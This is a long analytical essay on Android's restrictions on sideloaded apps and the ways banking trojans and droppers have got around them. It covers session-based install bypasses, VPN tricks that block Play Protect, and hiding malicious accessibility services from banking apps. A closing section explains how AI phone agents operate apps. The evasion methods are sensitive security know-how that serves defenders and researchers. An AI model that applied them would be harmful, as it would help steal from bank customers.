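Android's own installer labels every file it receives. It labels a file as downloaded if the file arrives with a reference to where it came from, such as a web page, and as local otherwise. Android restricts apps with either label. For other installers, Google describes the label as optional in its developer reference.

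In April 2022, Wai tied the restriction to a setting that phone makers could turn off (*Apply enhanced confirmation mode OEM config to Settings*, 2022). On a phone with this setting off, the accessibility switch worked for sideloaded apps too.

### From refusal to permission

Android keeps an internal setting called ACCESS_RESTRICTED_SETTINGS for each app. Google's notes on the code describe its three states. OmniROM, a custom version of Android, keeps a copy of these notes under the title *Add restricted settings UI in Settings accessibility screeen*.

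- **Deny** is the state of a newly sideloaded app. The entry for its accessibility service is grey, and the app's page in settings has no option for lifting the block.
- **Ignore** leaves the entry grey but adds an item to the menu on the app's page, "Allow restricted settings".
- **Allow** lets the user turn on the service as usual. It is the default, and apps from a store start in this state.

Suppose someone has downloaded an automation app from its developer's website and wants to turn on its accessibility service.

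1. The user opens the accessibility settings and taps the app's grey entry.
2. Android shows a box titled "Restricted setting", with the text "For your security, this setting is currently unavailable." The state changes from deny to ignore.
3. The user goes to the list of apps in settings, selects the app, opens the menu in the top corner and chooses "Allow restricted settings".
4. Android shows the lock screen and asks for the PIN, password or other proof that the user can unlock the phone. If the user passes, the state changes to allow.
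5. The user returns to the accessibility settings, turns on the switch and accepts the usual warning.

The message in step 2 didn't indicate that there were more steps. In May 2022, when a test version was available, *Android 13 is getting new sideloading restrictions, but they are good* (Android Authority, 2022) reported that users wouldn't be able to give sideloaded apps accessibility access at all. Rahman, who had discovered the restriction, only later updated the original article to mention the menu item.

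Users also had trouble finding the item. In *KDE Connect on Android won't allow "Device & app notifications" permission*, a forum discussion, one user could not find it until another explained that they had to tap the grey setting first. Niagara Launcher's *Restricted Settings Permission Issue*, a help page for an app that replaces Android's home screen, gives the same advice and warns that the menu never appears if the user opens the page through a shortcut in the launcher's own settings.

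The steps are presumably ordered so that nobody can lift the block without first seeing the refusal. The lock screen check should stop someone who picks up an unlocked phone, and it hinders malware that can press buttons but doesn't have the PIN. It doesn't stop a scammer who is coaching the owner.

The refusal also didn't explain the danger. Newer versions of Android warn that access "can put your personal and financial info at risk", according to Bayton's *Android 13 & up restricts permissions when apps are sideloaded*.

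### Notification access joins the list

Early test versions of Android 13 restricted only accessibility services. Later ones also restricted notification listeners, according to Rahman's *Android 13 Changelog*, written around the time of the release. Romero (2022), in *Android 13 Restricted setting feature blocks sideloaded apps from notifications*, reported this change on July 8, about five weeks before Android 13 came out.

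Without the restriction on notification access, criminals could have distributed an app like the fake BtcTurk apps of 2019 through a website and still read victims' one-time codes from their notifications.

Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* identified only these two restricted powers and criticized Google for being in no hurry to publish a list. Sideloaded apps could apparently still ask to draw over other apps or become device administrators in the usual way.

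### The same app by two routes

A smartwatch app needs notification access to copy messages to the watch. One buyer might download the app in a browser, and another might install it from a store.

| | Browser download | Store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What installs the app | Android's own installer, after the browser hands over the file | The store, in a session of its own |
| Label | Downloaded file | Store, or unspecified |
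| Starting state | Deny | Allow |
| What the user finds in the notification access settings | A grey entry that leads to a refusal | A working switch |
| What the user must do | See the refusal, find the menu item, unlock the phone, then turn on the switch | Turn on the switch |
| What the app can then read | Every app's notifications | Every app's notifications |

The restriction affects only how the user grants special access. Once the user has granted it, the sideloaded copy can do everything the store copy can.

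The restriction could also remain after a sideloaded app was replaced with a version from the Play Store. Gizchina's *Android 13 will further restrict sideloading app permissions* describes a test of the first beta in which testers sideloaded an old version of the alarm app Sleep as Android. The app used an accessibility service to stop people from silencing the alarm by switching off the phone. The service stayed blocked even after the testers updated the app through the Play Store. Google could still have changed this before the final release.

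### A sign that any app could copy

Any developer can use Android's session-based installation, and Android 13 didn't check whether the app that opened the session was really a store. Rahman noticed that the file manager Files by Google already installed apps this way. It could have labelled the files that users opened with it as local or downloaded, and Android would then have restricted the apps installed from them.

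The labels therefore worked only against installers whose developers chose to apply them. A criminal could leave the label out, and Android restricted apps from an unspecified source no more than apps from a store.

Criminals needed two apps to take advantage of this. The user would sideload a dropper, which would then install the banking trojan the way a store does, so the trojan would start in the allow state. Android would restrict the dropper, but that didn't matter if the dropper didn't need accessibility or notification access.

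A list of approved stores would have been harder to fool. But whoever kept the list would have had power over every alternative store. Google chose an inference that a new store could satisfy without asking anyone, and the same was true for a new dropper. (Android 15 later replaced the inference.)

### BugDrop, an early attempt

ThreatFabric's *2022 mobile threat landscape update* (2022), published on May 31, eleven weeks before Android 13's release, showed that the restriction could be avoided. ThreatFabric built two test apps that each installed another app. The first used the usual method of droppers on Google Play, and Android restricted the app it installed. The second avoided the restriction by using a slightly different installation process. ThreatFabric predicted that most criminals would adapt quickly unless Google took a stricter approach.

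On August 16, the day after the release, ThreatFabric described a dropper that someone seemed to be building for this purpose. Its researchers had been examining Xenomorph, a banking trojan, and were surprised to find a Russian app among its targets, because banking malware rarely attacks people in Russia and its neighbours. The fake login page for that app was on a different server from the others. The researchers found an open folder on that server containing two samples of Xenomorph and an unfamiliar app that posed as a QR code reader.

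The unfamiliar app asked for accessibility access and downloaded Xenomorph, but couldn't install it because its makers had forgotten to declare the permission that an app needs to install others. It could only send them an error message. ThreatFabric named it BugDrop because of its many faults.

Most of BugDrop's code came from Brox, malware that criminals had used as teaching material in a paid course. ThreatFabric's *BugDrop* (2022) bases its conclusion about restricted settings on text in the installation code that refers to session-based installation and wasn't in Brox. This is fairly thin evidence of what the makers intended, though it fits the timing. BugDrop was also badly suited to the task in one respect, because it requested accessibility access for itself, which Android 13 would have blocked too if the victim had downloaded BugDrop in a browser.

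### SecuriDropper and Zombinder

More than a year passed before ThreatFabric saw criminals use the method on a large scale. In November 2023, its *Bypassing Android 13 Restrictions with SecuriDropper* (2023) described a dropper that other criminals could use to deliver their own malware.

1. The victim downloads what looks like an ordinary app. The samples that ThreatFabric lists were named "Google" and "Chrome".
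2. The app asks for permission to use the phone's shared storage and to install and delete other apps.
3. It checks whether the malware is already on the phone. If not, it displays a message, adapted to the phone's language, that something went wrong and that the user should tap "Reinstall".
4. When the victim taps the button, SecuriDropper installs the malware in a session, as a store would.
5. The malware opens and asks for accessibility access. The switch works normally because Android has not restricted the app.

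The victim still had to turn on the switch and accept the warning in step 5. SecuriDropper bypassed the protection that Android 13 had added but not the earlier protection. The victim also had to allow the dropper to install apps, and the "Reinstall" message made this look like a repair.

ThreatFabric found criminals distributing SecuriDropper through phishing websites to install SpyNote, spyware that relies on accessibility access to capture text messages, call logs and screen recordings. They also distributed it through the chat platform Discord to install the banking trojan ERMAC.

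At about the same time, a service called Zombinder began advertising that it could get around restricted settings. Zombinder attaches a dropper to a legitimate app, so the victim gets a working app along with the malware. The service had been available since at least 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *Dropper Service Bypassing Android Security Restrictions to Install Malware*. The Hacker News (2023) reports that observers suspected it had shut down earlier that year. Its builders, the programs customers use to make these combined apps, cost $1,000.

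Zombinder's customers also got a builder for a plain dropper without the legitimate app. ThreatFabric noticed that the description matched SecuriDropper quite well, but had no definite evidence that the two were connected.

Google didn't dispute the bypass in its reply to The Hacker News. It called restricted settings "an extra layer of protection on top of the user confirmation" and said that Play Protect could block harmful apps or warn users about them. Tests by Xu and colleagues showed that Play Protect was a weak second defence.

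Android 14, released in 2023, did not change the mechanism. Kaspersky explains that it still exempted apps installed through a session, and that a sideloaded app could still use a session to install another app.

### The cost to F-Droid and its users

Restricted settings also blocked apps that Google had not meant to restrict. Gadgetbridge, an open-source app that connects phones to smartwatches and fitness bands, needs notification access because it sends the phone's notifications to the watch by default. The F-Droid bug report *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+* describes a user who had installed Gadgetbridge from F-Droid and found the switch for notification access greyed out.

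The report compares copies of the Bangle.js watch version of Gadgetbridge from F-Droid and Google Play. On Android 13, the user could turn on notification access for the Google Play copy but not for the F-Droid copy.

F-Droid was a store, but its app didn't yet use session-based installation. The user got around the block by sending the phone a command from a computer through ADB, a developer tool, and asked F-Droid to adopt session-based installation. F-Droid's official app appears to have done so since. In *Set session installer package source to STORE type*, a developer proposed a similar fix for another session-based installer, which was to label the apps it installs as coming from a store.

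The inference could barely distinguish a legitimate app store from malware, because F-Droid's developers and the makers of SecuriDropper could both avoid the restriction by changing how their apps installed others. Until F-Droid made that change, its users had to find a hidden menu item before they could grant the restricted access, while SecuriDropper's victims could grant it with the usual switch.

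Developers of affected apps began publishing instructions for lifting the restriction. Gadgetbridge's *Notifications* page tells users to choose "Allow restricted settings" in the menu. Rebble's *Restricted Settings* does the same for the Pebble smartwatch app, which doesn't work properly until the restriction is lifted. Even ESET, which had exposed several of the trojans that made the restriction necessary, has a help page showing customers who install its security app from a file how to lift it.

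Google has also published the steps for lifting the block. On its help page, it acknowledges that some legitimate apps, such as those for people with disabilities, need the block lifted, and it advises users to do so only if they trust the developer. It also lists signs of a scam, such as unexpected messages, spelling mistakes and requests that make no sense, though a carefully written fake app would show few of them.

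### How much the block achieved

Restricted settings blocked the simplest attack, in which the victim downloads a trojan from a link and immediately turns on its accessibility service. They also affected droppers on Google Play that still passed the trojan to Android's own installer. In May 2022, ThreatFabric reported one such dropper, a fake cleaning app with more than 5,000 installations that delivered the Hydra trojan. After Android 13, its makers would have had to change how it installed Hydra or persuade each victim to find the menu item.

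ThreatFabric describes criminals who phone people, pose as a bank's technical staff and talk them into installing an app. Such a caller can also direct the victim to the grey switch, then to the menu, and wait while the victim unlocks the phone. The extra steps give the victim more time to become suspicious, so some calls may fail.

Kaspersky concluded that the restrictions in Android 13 and 14 would stop only old malware. It is right about the mechanism, which any criminal who knew the method could avoid. But malware doesn't all improve at once, and criminals who kept using old droppers would have lost victims. At the $1,000 price of Zombinder's builders, catching up was probably affordable for a gang that empties bank accounts, but less so for an amateur.

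The number of thefts the block prevented is much harder to estimate. ThreatFabric doesn't report how many devices SecuriDropper infected, and Kaspersky bases its argument on how the restriction works, without comparing infection rates. Google's 2023 reply contained no figures.

The delay before SecuriDropper is weak evidence that the block worked. Criminals may have needed time to develop a reliable dropper, but they also had little reason to hurry while many of their victims' phones still ran older versions of Android. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to compare similar users on Android 12 and Android 13 who encountered the same malicious links, and count how many in each group got a trojan with accessibility access.

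## 2023 to 2026: narrower limits, and the trojans that persist

Restricted settings depended on how an app was installed, and criminals learned to make a dropper look like an app store. Starting with Android 14 in 2023, Google added limits based on other factors, such as what an app is displaying, who developed it, and whether the user is on a phone call. Android 17 has an optional mode in which most apps can't use an accessibility service. Many banks have also built checks into their own apps.

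Trojans were still taking over phones and emptying bank accounts in late 2026. Published reports on four cases explain how criminals avoided some of these limits, but often leave it unclear whether the other limits ever hindered them.

### Hiding codes and buttons from other apps

Since Android 14, a developer can mark part of an app's screen as sensitive with the accessibilityDataSensitive setting. Android then lets only services with the Accessibility Tool label read that part or act on it. If an authenticator app marks its codes, a blind user's screen reader can still speak them, but an unlabelled trojan can't copy them. A bank can similarly protect the button that confirms a payment.

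Fratantonio and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2017, but with full access only for services that had the system's signature. Android 14 relies on the label instead, so independent developers' screen readers keep working.

Developers already had FLAG_SECURE, which keeps a window out of screenshots and screen recordings. In *Android 14 security feature aims to block malware from stealing 2FA codes*, Rahman (2026) compared it with the new marking by building a mock authenticator that displayed a code without protection, with FLAG_SECURE, and with the marking. The marking had a different name in the test version of Android 14. Only the marking kept the code from an accessibility service.

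A bank needs both protections, because some trojans record the screen as well. ThreatFabric's *Uncovering StreamRat* describes a trojan that combines an accessibility service with Android's screen-recording interface. Its makers advertised it to Spanish speakers on Meta's platforms and TikTok as a free TV-streaming service. The advertisements reached about 570,000 people, but this figure is not a count of infected phones.

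The marking protects only apps whose developers use it, and most of the authenticator apps that Xu and colleagues tested left their codes readable. It also depends on developers honestly labelling their apps as accessibility tools, and Rahman saw nothing to stop malware from using that label. On Google Play, such an app would need convincing features for disabled people, but nobody reviews an app on a criminal's website. The marking also doesn't help against a fake login page, because the victim types the password into the malware's own window.

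Android 15, released in 2024, applies a similar idea to notifications. When a notification contains a one-time code, the system hides the text from most notification listeners. Companion apps for smartwatches are an exception, since people expect to read their messages on the watch. Banks and messaging apps don't have to do anything to get this protection.

An app like the fake BtcTurk apps of 2019 would therefore receive the notification without the code. But malware with permission to read text messages can take the code from the message itself, and an accessibility service can read it when the message is on the screen.

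### Checking where an app came from

Android 15 also replaced Android 13's method of recognising stores, which relied on whether an app was installed through a session. Under the new system, enhanced confirmation mode, Android trusts an installer only if it came with the phone or is on a list built into the system software. Even then, Android restricts the app if the installer labels it as a local or downloaded file.

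Android doesn't treat an app as a trusted installer just because the app came from a trusted store. If a criminal gets a dropper onto a trusted store and the dropper then installs a trojan, Android restricts the trojan.

The restrictions now also cover more powers. Bayton lists drawing over other apps alongside accessibility and notification access. Enhanced confirmation mode also covers device administration, usage access (which reveals which apps a person opens), text message permissions, and becoming the default app for calls or texts. The user can still lift the block through "Allow restricted settings".

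Unless someone adds a new app store to the list, Android treats apps installed by that store much like apps installed by a dropper. Google had avoided this problem in Android 13.

Droppers that imitate stores are still common. In April 2026, the mobile security company Zimperium (2026) described session-based installation as a strategy that modern banking trojans share for getting past the limits on sideloaded apps. Group-IB, another security company, saw criminals in Uzbekistan switch in 2025 from sending victims the trojans directly to using droppers. Imitating a store shouldn't work against enhanced confirmation mode, so the method may remain common because many phones still run Android 13 or 14.

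Google has also tried to stop dangerous apps before they are installed. In April 2026, it extended a stricter version of Play Protect to all Android users in Malaysia, according to the anoni.net community's *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026). This version blocks apps from browsers, messaging apps or file managers if they request permissions that criminals often abuse for financial fraud. A dropper that requests none of these permissions might still get through, and the trojan would then come from the dropper rather than from a browser.

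In August 2025, Google announced its newest check, under which phones with its apps and services would install apps, including sideloaded ones, only from developers who had proved their identity to Google. The developer must also register the app's name and its signing key, the cryptographic key that ties every version of an app to the same developer.

Google planned to introduce the developer verification requirement in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026, and in other countries from 2027. It also promised a slower route for experienced users who want to install apps from unverified developers.

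An identity check can't show whether an app is safe, and a criminal may be able to use a stolen identity or pay someone else to register. But the check should make it harder for criminals to return under a new name after Google has blocked one of their apps.

### Blocking the switch during phone calls

A scammer who poses as a bank employee can explain away any warning the victim sees during a call. Google responded in 2025, with Android 16, by blocking changes to some settings during calls. *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Android now prevents people from enabling accessibility or turning off Play Protect during calls with unknown contacts. *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the in-call protections stop people from sideloading apps.

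In December 2026, Google extended the block to Developer options, a settings menu for programmers. The RatHat trojan abuses ADB, which is turned on from this menu.

The scammer can get around the block by telling the victim to hang up, follow written instructions and wait for another call. But this gives the victim a few minutes off the phone in which they may think or call the real bank. The block does nothing when the victim never speaks to anyone, for example because a fake app gives the instructions in pictures.

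### Android 17's Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection turns on Android's strictest security settings with one switch. Google launched it with Android 16 for people at particular risk, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants it. While the mode is on, nobody can turn off Play Protect, and the phone installs apps only from trusted sources.

On October 1, 2026, Google announced that Advanced Protection mode in Android 17 also limits accessibility services to verified apps in the Accessibility Tool category. Lee (2026), in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*, writes that apps abusing these services "remain a primary vector" for fraud and scams. The word "verified" suggests that a developer can't qualify just by adding the label to a file, which would close the gap that Rahman noticed.

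Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) described the change in March, months before Google's announcement. Screen readers, switch controls, voice controls and Braille displays keep their access, but apps that Google's store rules don't count as accessibility tools lose it, including password managers, automation apps and antivirus programs.

Password managers that lose this access can usually use autofill instead, but an automation app like Tasker has no such alternative. A disabled person who uses such an app to operate the phone must therefore choose between the app and Advanced Protection, because an app's category depends on its purpose, not on who uses it.

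In December 2026, Google added a three-hour pause for Advanced Protection, after which the mode turns back on automatically. Keverenge (2026), in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection*, gives the example of installing an app from outside Google Play. Previously, users had to turn off the whole mode and remember to turn it on again.

The pause may also lift the accessibility limit. Keverenge describes it as pausing the mode's protections in general, but neither Keverenge nor Pogorelec mentions accessibility when discussing the pause. It is also unclear what happens to an automation app's service after the three hours.

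If the pause does lift the limit, a scammer could ask the victim to use it, and three hours would be more than enough time for a theft. Without the pause, some people would probably turn off Advanced Protection to install one app and forget to turn it back on, leaving themselves exposed for much longer.

### How banks look for malicious services

An Android app can check which accessibility services are running. Banking apps typically use this to look for malicious ones, then warn the customer or refuse to work, according to *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026).

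Some banks have acted together. In September 2023, major retail banks in Singapore added measures that detect malware on a customer's phone and can then block the banking app or prompt a call from the bank. In February 2024, Hong Kong's retail banks began restricting their apps on phones with suspicious apps.

By October 2024, Hong Kong's banks had reported no new cases of malware manipulating banking apps since the measure began, compared with more than 30 in 2023. The anoni.net community takes these figures from a letter by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator. The drop is encouraging, but it covers only about eight months and a small number of cases. Banks may also miss thefts by malware that hides from their checks.

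Such checks can also shut out disabled customers. If a bank's app refuses to open when it finds an unfamiliar accessibility service, someone who controls their phone through a small developer's app can't use the bank's app. They may be unable to turn the service off even briefly, because they may need it to operate the phone. Hong Kong's figures count fraud cases, so they don't measure how many customers lost access.

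A bank could reduce the problem by accepting services that have the Accessibility Tool label and came from a trusted store. Its app could also show a warning instead of refusing to open, but customers may well ignore another warning if a scammer has already persuaded them to turn on the service.

### FjordPhantom: hiding the service from the bank

Criminals can remove the check from a copy of a bank's app and persuade the victim to install it, but banking apps often detect changes to their own code. FjordPhantom, malware that the Norwegian security company Promon identified, avoids detection by leaving the app's code unchanged and changing the environment it runs in.

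1. The victim installs what looks like the bank's app. It is really a host app with the genuine banking app inside it.
2. The victim also turns on a malicious accessibility service.
3. The host runs the banking app within its own process. Android treats the two as one app, so the sandbox no longer separates them.
4. When the banking app asks which accessibility services are running, the host intercepts the request and conceals the malicious one.
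5. The banking app opens as usual, and the service can read its screen, record what the victim types and press its buttons.

Minn and colleagues, some of whom work at Promon, tested how many banking and finance apps in East and Southeast Asia would run in this way. Their system downloaded each app from Google Play, ran it normally for 30 seconds, then ran it again inside a host that suppressed the first warning about accessibility services. They counted the app as vulnerable if it kept running and resistant if it crashed. They ended each test there, without accessing anyone's account.

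Of the 83 apps, 36 (43%) were vulnerable. The share was 75% in Singapore, 58% in Indonesia and 57% in Thailand, but only 15% in Japan and 13% in South Korea. These are small groups. Singapore's figure, for instance, is six apps out of eight. (The paper's list of apps by country adds up to 90, but its percentages fit a total of 83.)

Singapore's result is still surprising, because major banks there had added anti-malware measures in 2023. The eight apps may have included some from smaller companies. Or the measures may have worked well against ordinary trojans but not against a host that gave the app false information.

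The test can understate or overstate an app's protection. If an app keeps running, its user hasn't necessarily lost money, since the bank may detect the fraud on its own servers. An app that crashes may simply be incompatible with the host. The researchers also estimate that the attack puts about 225 million people at risk, but that is the number of downloads of the 36 apps. A victim would still have to install a fake version of the app and turn on the service.

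Of the 83 apps, 80 contained code to detect that they were running in a virtual environment. The paper reports that 46 of those 80 were vulnerable, which can't be right, because only 36 apps were vulnerable altogether. The 46 are probably the ones that resisted. Even so, about a third or more of the apps with such code failed the test, so the code doesn't guarantee protection.

Six of the eight apps that used a "protector", a tool that combines several defences, were resistant. The researchers recommend this kind of tool and give Promon's own product as an example. Eight apps are too few to show how much these tools help.

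### RemControl and the Taiwanese thefts: cutting off Play Protect

Group-IB described RemControl in September 2026. It targets banking customers of over 30 institutions in France, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Canada and parts of the Gulf. Its makers created fake Google Play pages for TVTap, a TV-streaming app that isn't on Google Play, so its users are used to getting it elsewhere. In *New Android malware RemControl steals banking PINs and blocks removal attempts*, Markovic (2026) reports that six of the websites offered the malware only to mobile devices in Italy. Tracking code on the pages suggests that the criminals were also buying advertisements on Meta's platforms.

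The victim first installs a dropper, which displays a fake update screen. When the victim taps "install", the dropper requests permission to start a VPN. A VPN normally sends a phone's internet traffic through another computer for privacy, but this one discards the Google Play Store app's traffic so that Play Protect can't scan the trojan. Group-IB calls this "a recurring pattern" in droppers (Coker, 2026, *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control*).

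Advanced Protection prevents anyone from turning off Play Protect, but that alone wouldn't address this trick, because the scanner stays on and loses its connection. The mode's limits on sideloading and accessibility would be more useful.

The dropper also creates a new signing key on the phone and signs the trojan with it, so that scanners can't recognise the trojan by its certificate or by a fingerprint of the file. Google's identity checks could make this difficult, because a developer can't have registered a key that is created during the attack. But none of the countries that Markovic names was among the first four on Google's timetable.

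RemControl requests accessibility access as soon as it is installed. It can then cover banking apps with fake login pages, send the criminals a map of the text and buttons on the screen, and let them tap and type remotely. It can also reconstruct the victim's unlock pattern on ten versions of Android. If the victim tries to remove the trojan, turn off its accessibility service or reset the phone, it takes them away from the settings page.

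It is unclear from the published accounts whether Android initially blocked RemControl's accessibility switch. IntelFusions' *Android trojan cuts off Play Protect with a fake VPN* (2026) reports that the dropper hands the trojan to "Android's own package installer". This could mean the ordinary installer, which would trigger the block on Android 13, or PackageInstaller, Android's interface for session-based installation, which would avoid it.

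Criminals in Taiwan also used a VPN. From September 2026, people there reported that money had disappeared from their online bank accounts. By November 21, the police had received more than 100 reports, with losses of over NT$17.42 million. The thefts affected customers of 18 banks, a securities firm and three electronic payment companies, according to udn科技玩家's *18家銀行用戶遭盜轉1742萬原因曝光！竟是下載追劇APP被植入惡意程式* (2026). A flaw in a single bank's app is unlikely to explain thefts across so many companies.

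Police examined some victims' phones and found a fake app for watching short dramas. 張 (2026) gives the police account of the attack in *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬*.

1. The victim downloads the app from an unofficial website or through an advertisement.
2. The app shows a fake "Google Play update" and asks to set up a VPN, which blocks the phone's built-in security checks. It then installs a trojan that has no icon.
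3. Tutorial screens appear again and again until the victim turns on the trojan's accessibility service.
4. The trojan covers the screen and takes 12 kinds of permission within tens of seconds, including text messages, camera, microphone and device administration.
5. The criminals record passwords and wait until the middle of the night to operate the banking app. The trojan can read one-time codes and delete the messages that contained them.

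In step 4, the trojan gave itself the same sort of access that Svpeng had in 2017. On Android 15, enhanced confirmation mode should have restricted a sideloaded app's access to text messages and device administration. The published accounts don't give the victims' Android versions, so the phones may have been running an older version, or the tutorial may have shown people how to lift the restrictions.

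Some thefts in the Taiwanese total may not have involved the trojan. The anoni.net community notes that in some cases, someone had logged in to the victim's account from an unknown device. Criminals could have done this with stolen passwords, without operating the victim's phone.

### Gigabud: moving the bank's app to a work profile

The Gigabud trojan evades a different protection, the bank's own search for malware. In *Android malware creates a hidden copy of your banking app*, Arntz (2026) reports another Group-IB investigation, which found that Gigabud can set up a work profile on the victim's phone. Android keeps apps in a work profile separate from those in the personal profile.

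The victim sideloads a fake airline, tax or government app, which asks for accessibility access and permission to draw over other apps. The app reports which banking apps are on the phone and uses fake login pages to steal the victim's bank details and the phone's PIN. The criminals then install Vwork, an altered version of the open-source tool Shelter, which people use to run second copies of apps. Vwork creates the work profile and puts a copy of the banking app into it. The criminals operate this copy remotely and can hide what they are doing behind a black screen.

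A bank might detect Gigabud in the personal profile but fail to connect it with a payment made from the work profile. As with FjordPhantom, the criminals don't need to alter the bank's code, because they can run its app where the app's checks may not find the malware. Group-IB presents this as a potential weakness in banks' systems. The method would not work against a bank that links both copies of its app to the same phone and compares their warnings.

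Work profiles have legitimate uses, so Android can't simply block them. A banking app could refuse to run in one, but this would inconvenience people who keep it there for privacy or use it for their job.

### ArcticRAT: choosing whom to rob

ArcticRAT originally targeted 11 cryptocurrency apps. Zimperium analysed 78 samples and found that some versions since July 2026 use Grok, xAI's AI model, to sort the information they steal. Criminals can switch this feature on remotely, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ArcticRAT Cybercrime Gang Uses AI to Profile Victims' Finances*. The feature looks for financial apps, picks out text messages with one-time codes or account balances, and estimates how much money the victim has.

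Operating someone's phone by hand takes time, and the sorting lets criminals spend that time on the victims with the most to lose. It doesn't help ArcticRAT get past Android's limits.

According to Francemobiles' *Un malware Android s'appuie sur l'IA pour repérer les comptes bancaires* (2026), ArcticRAT can show a black screen and turn the brightness down to zero, so that the phone appears to be off while the criminals operate it. It can also show a fake lock screen to steal the PIN. The criminals distribute it through text messages, advertisements and links on forums, using fake Google Play pages and imitations of apps such as Amazon and TikTok. Francemobiles doesn't specify which special access ArcticRAT uses or how it reads text messages, so it is unclear how most of Android's limits affect it.

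### Which limits the four cases met

The block during phone calls probably didn't affect any of these cases, because the criminals reached their victims through websites, messages and advertisements. The table lists the other limits that were on by default or that developers could add.

| | RemControl | Taiwanese thefts | Gigabud | ArcticRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play Protect's scan | Avoided with a VPN | VPN meant to avoid it | Unknown | Unknown |
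| Restrictions on sideloaded apps | Unknown; the accounts of its installation are ambiguous | Unknown; tutorial screens may have helped victims lift them | Unknown; victims did sideload the app | Unknown |
| Screens marked as sensitive | Avoided where victims typed into fake login pages | Unknown | Avoided where victims typed into fake login pages | Unknown |
| Codes hidden from notification listeners | Unknown | Avoided by reading text messages directly | Unknown | Unknown; it reads text messages, but the method is unreported |
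| The bank's own checks | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly avoided with a work profile | Unknown |

Advanced Protection would probably have stopped most of these attacks at the start, because it blocks sideloaded apps as well as unverified accessibility services. None of the accounts mentions a victim who had it on. The accessibility limit requires Android 17, and Google announced it only in October 2026, after criminals had begun using RemControl and Gigabud in these ways. People also have to turn the mode on beforehand, and someone looking for a TV app that Google Play doesn't offer has a reason to leave it off.

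## 2025 to 2026: AI agents that operate a phone

A phone agent has to read other apps' screens and press their buttons, two abilities that banking trojans also rely on. The makers of Cerberus wrote separate code for each app they attacked, which an agent's developer doesn't have to do because an AI model determines what to press from what is on the screen. Research groups have published many such agents, and in December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released one built into a phone.

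### One request, step by step

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that research agents share. ByteDance gives "Book me a car to the office" as an example request for its own assistant, according to Ma's *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus in China’s smartphone* (2026). Given that request, an agent would go through roughly these steps.

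1. The agent stores the request, because it has to include it every time it contacts the AI model.
2. It takes a screenshot. Some agents also fetch a list of the elements on the screen, with the position, identifier and text of each one.
3. It may draw numbered boxes around the buttons and fields. It then sends the picture, the request and a record of its earlier actions to a vision-language model, an AI model that handles images as well as text. This model usually runs on a company's servers.
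4. The model compares the screen with the request and returns one action, such as tapping element 3, the destination field.
5. The agent turns the answer into a command for the phone. A tap becomes a pair of coordinates. The agent can also enter text or press the back and home buttons.
6. The ride-hailing app responds by showing a list of saved addresses. The agent goes back to step 2 with a new screenshot, and over the next few rounds the model picks the office, a type of car and the order button.
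7. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete, when an error stops it, or when the agent reaches its maximum number of rounds.

An agent's user sets a task at the start, and the model then selects each press based on what the app displays, whereas someone using a voice-control service decides on every press. If the app opens with an unexpected offer, the model can close it, while a fixed script might fail. However, even the agent's developer can't list in advance which buttons it will press.

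An agent can leave some decisions to the user. Doubao's assistant, for example, orders milk tea but has the user confirm the payment, according to the Chinese finance column *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026).

### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

Most agents work mainly from screenshots. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) explains that screenshots are easy to get in almost any app and show what the user sees. The accessibility tree gives an agent the exact text and position of each element, but its quality depends on how well the app's developer labelled them.

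Agents seem to do better when they can use both screenshots and the accessibility tree. Cen and colleagues list the scores of ten systems on AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on Android phones. The four that could use both completed between 76.7% and 84.5% of the tasks, while the six that used only screenshots completed between 65.9% and 75%. The systems also ran on different AI models, so the tree may not account for the whole gap. Several of those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

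Screenshots also reveal information unrelated to the task. A screenshot taken while an agent books a car may include a notification from a friend, and one of the home screen may show the icon of a health app. Cen and colleagues created 50 fictional users and inserted their personal details into screenshots from tasks in 16 apps. AI models extracted sensitive details with a success rate of up to 82.5%. By combining clues from several screens, they could also infer a user's profile about 70% of the time.

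The company that runs the model, or anyone who gained access to its records, could do the same with real screenshots. Hiding private information on the screen that the task didn't require cut profiling success by up to 58% and the agents' performance by only about 8%. The accessibility tree would need similar filtering, because it contains much of the same text.

### Three routes to control

An agent can get its access from the user, from a connected computer or from the phone's manufacturer.

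| | Accessibility service on the phone | ADB from a computer | Access built in by the manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user switches on | The agent's service, in the accessibility settings | USB or wireless debugging, in Developer options | No special access switch, because the manufacturer has already granted the permissions |
| What the agent can reach | Text and buttons in other apps, screenshots, taps, swipes and typing | Screenshots, lists of elements, taps, typing and many system commands | Whatever the manufacturer allows |
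| Main limits | Restricted settings, Google Play's policy, screens marked as sensitive, Advanced Protection | The user has to authorise the computer; FLAG_SECURE keeps windows out of screenshots | The manufacturer's own rules, and apps that detect or refuse the agent |

An accessibility service gives an agent everything the loop requires once the user turns on a single setting. But app developers can mark content as sensitive, which blocks agents without the Accessibility Tool label from accessing it.

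The five open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested run on a computer and use ADB, which gives the computer a command line (shell) with powers that ordinary apps lack. Google's limits on accessibility services mostly don't affect these agents, since they can work without installing one. Zhang and colleagues object that such agents turn a developer tool into a lasting weakness on ordinary people's phones, because users have to keep debugging on.

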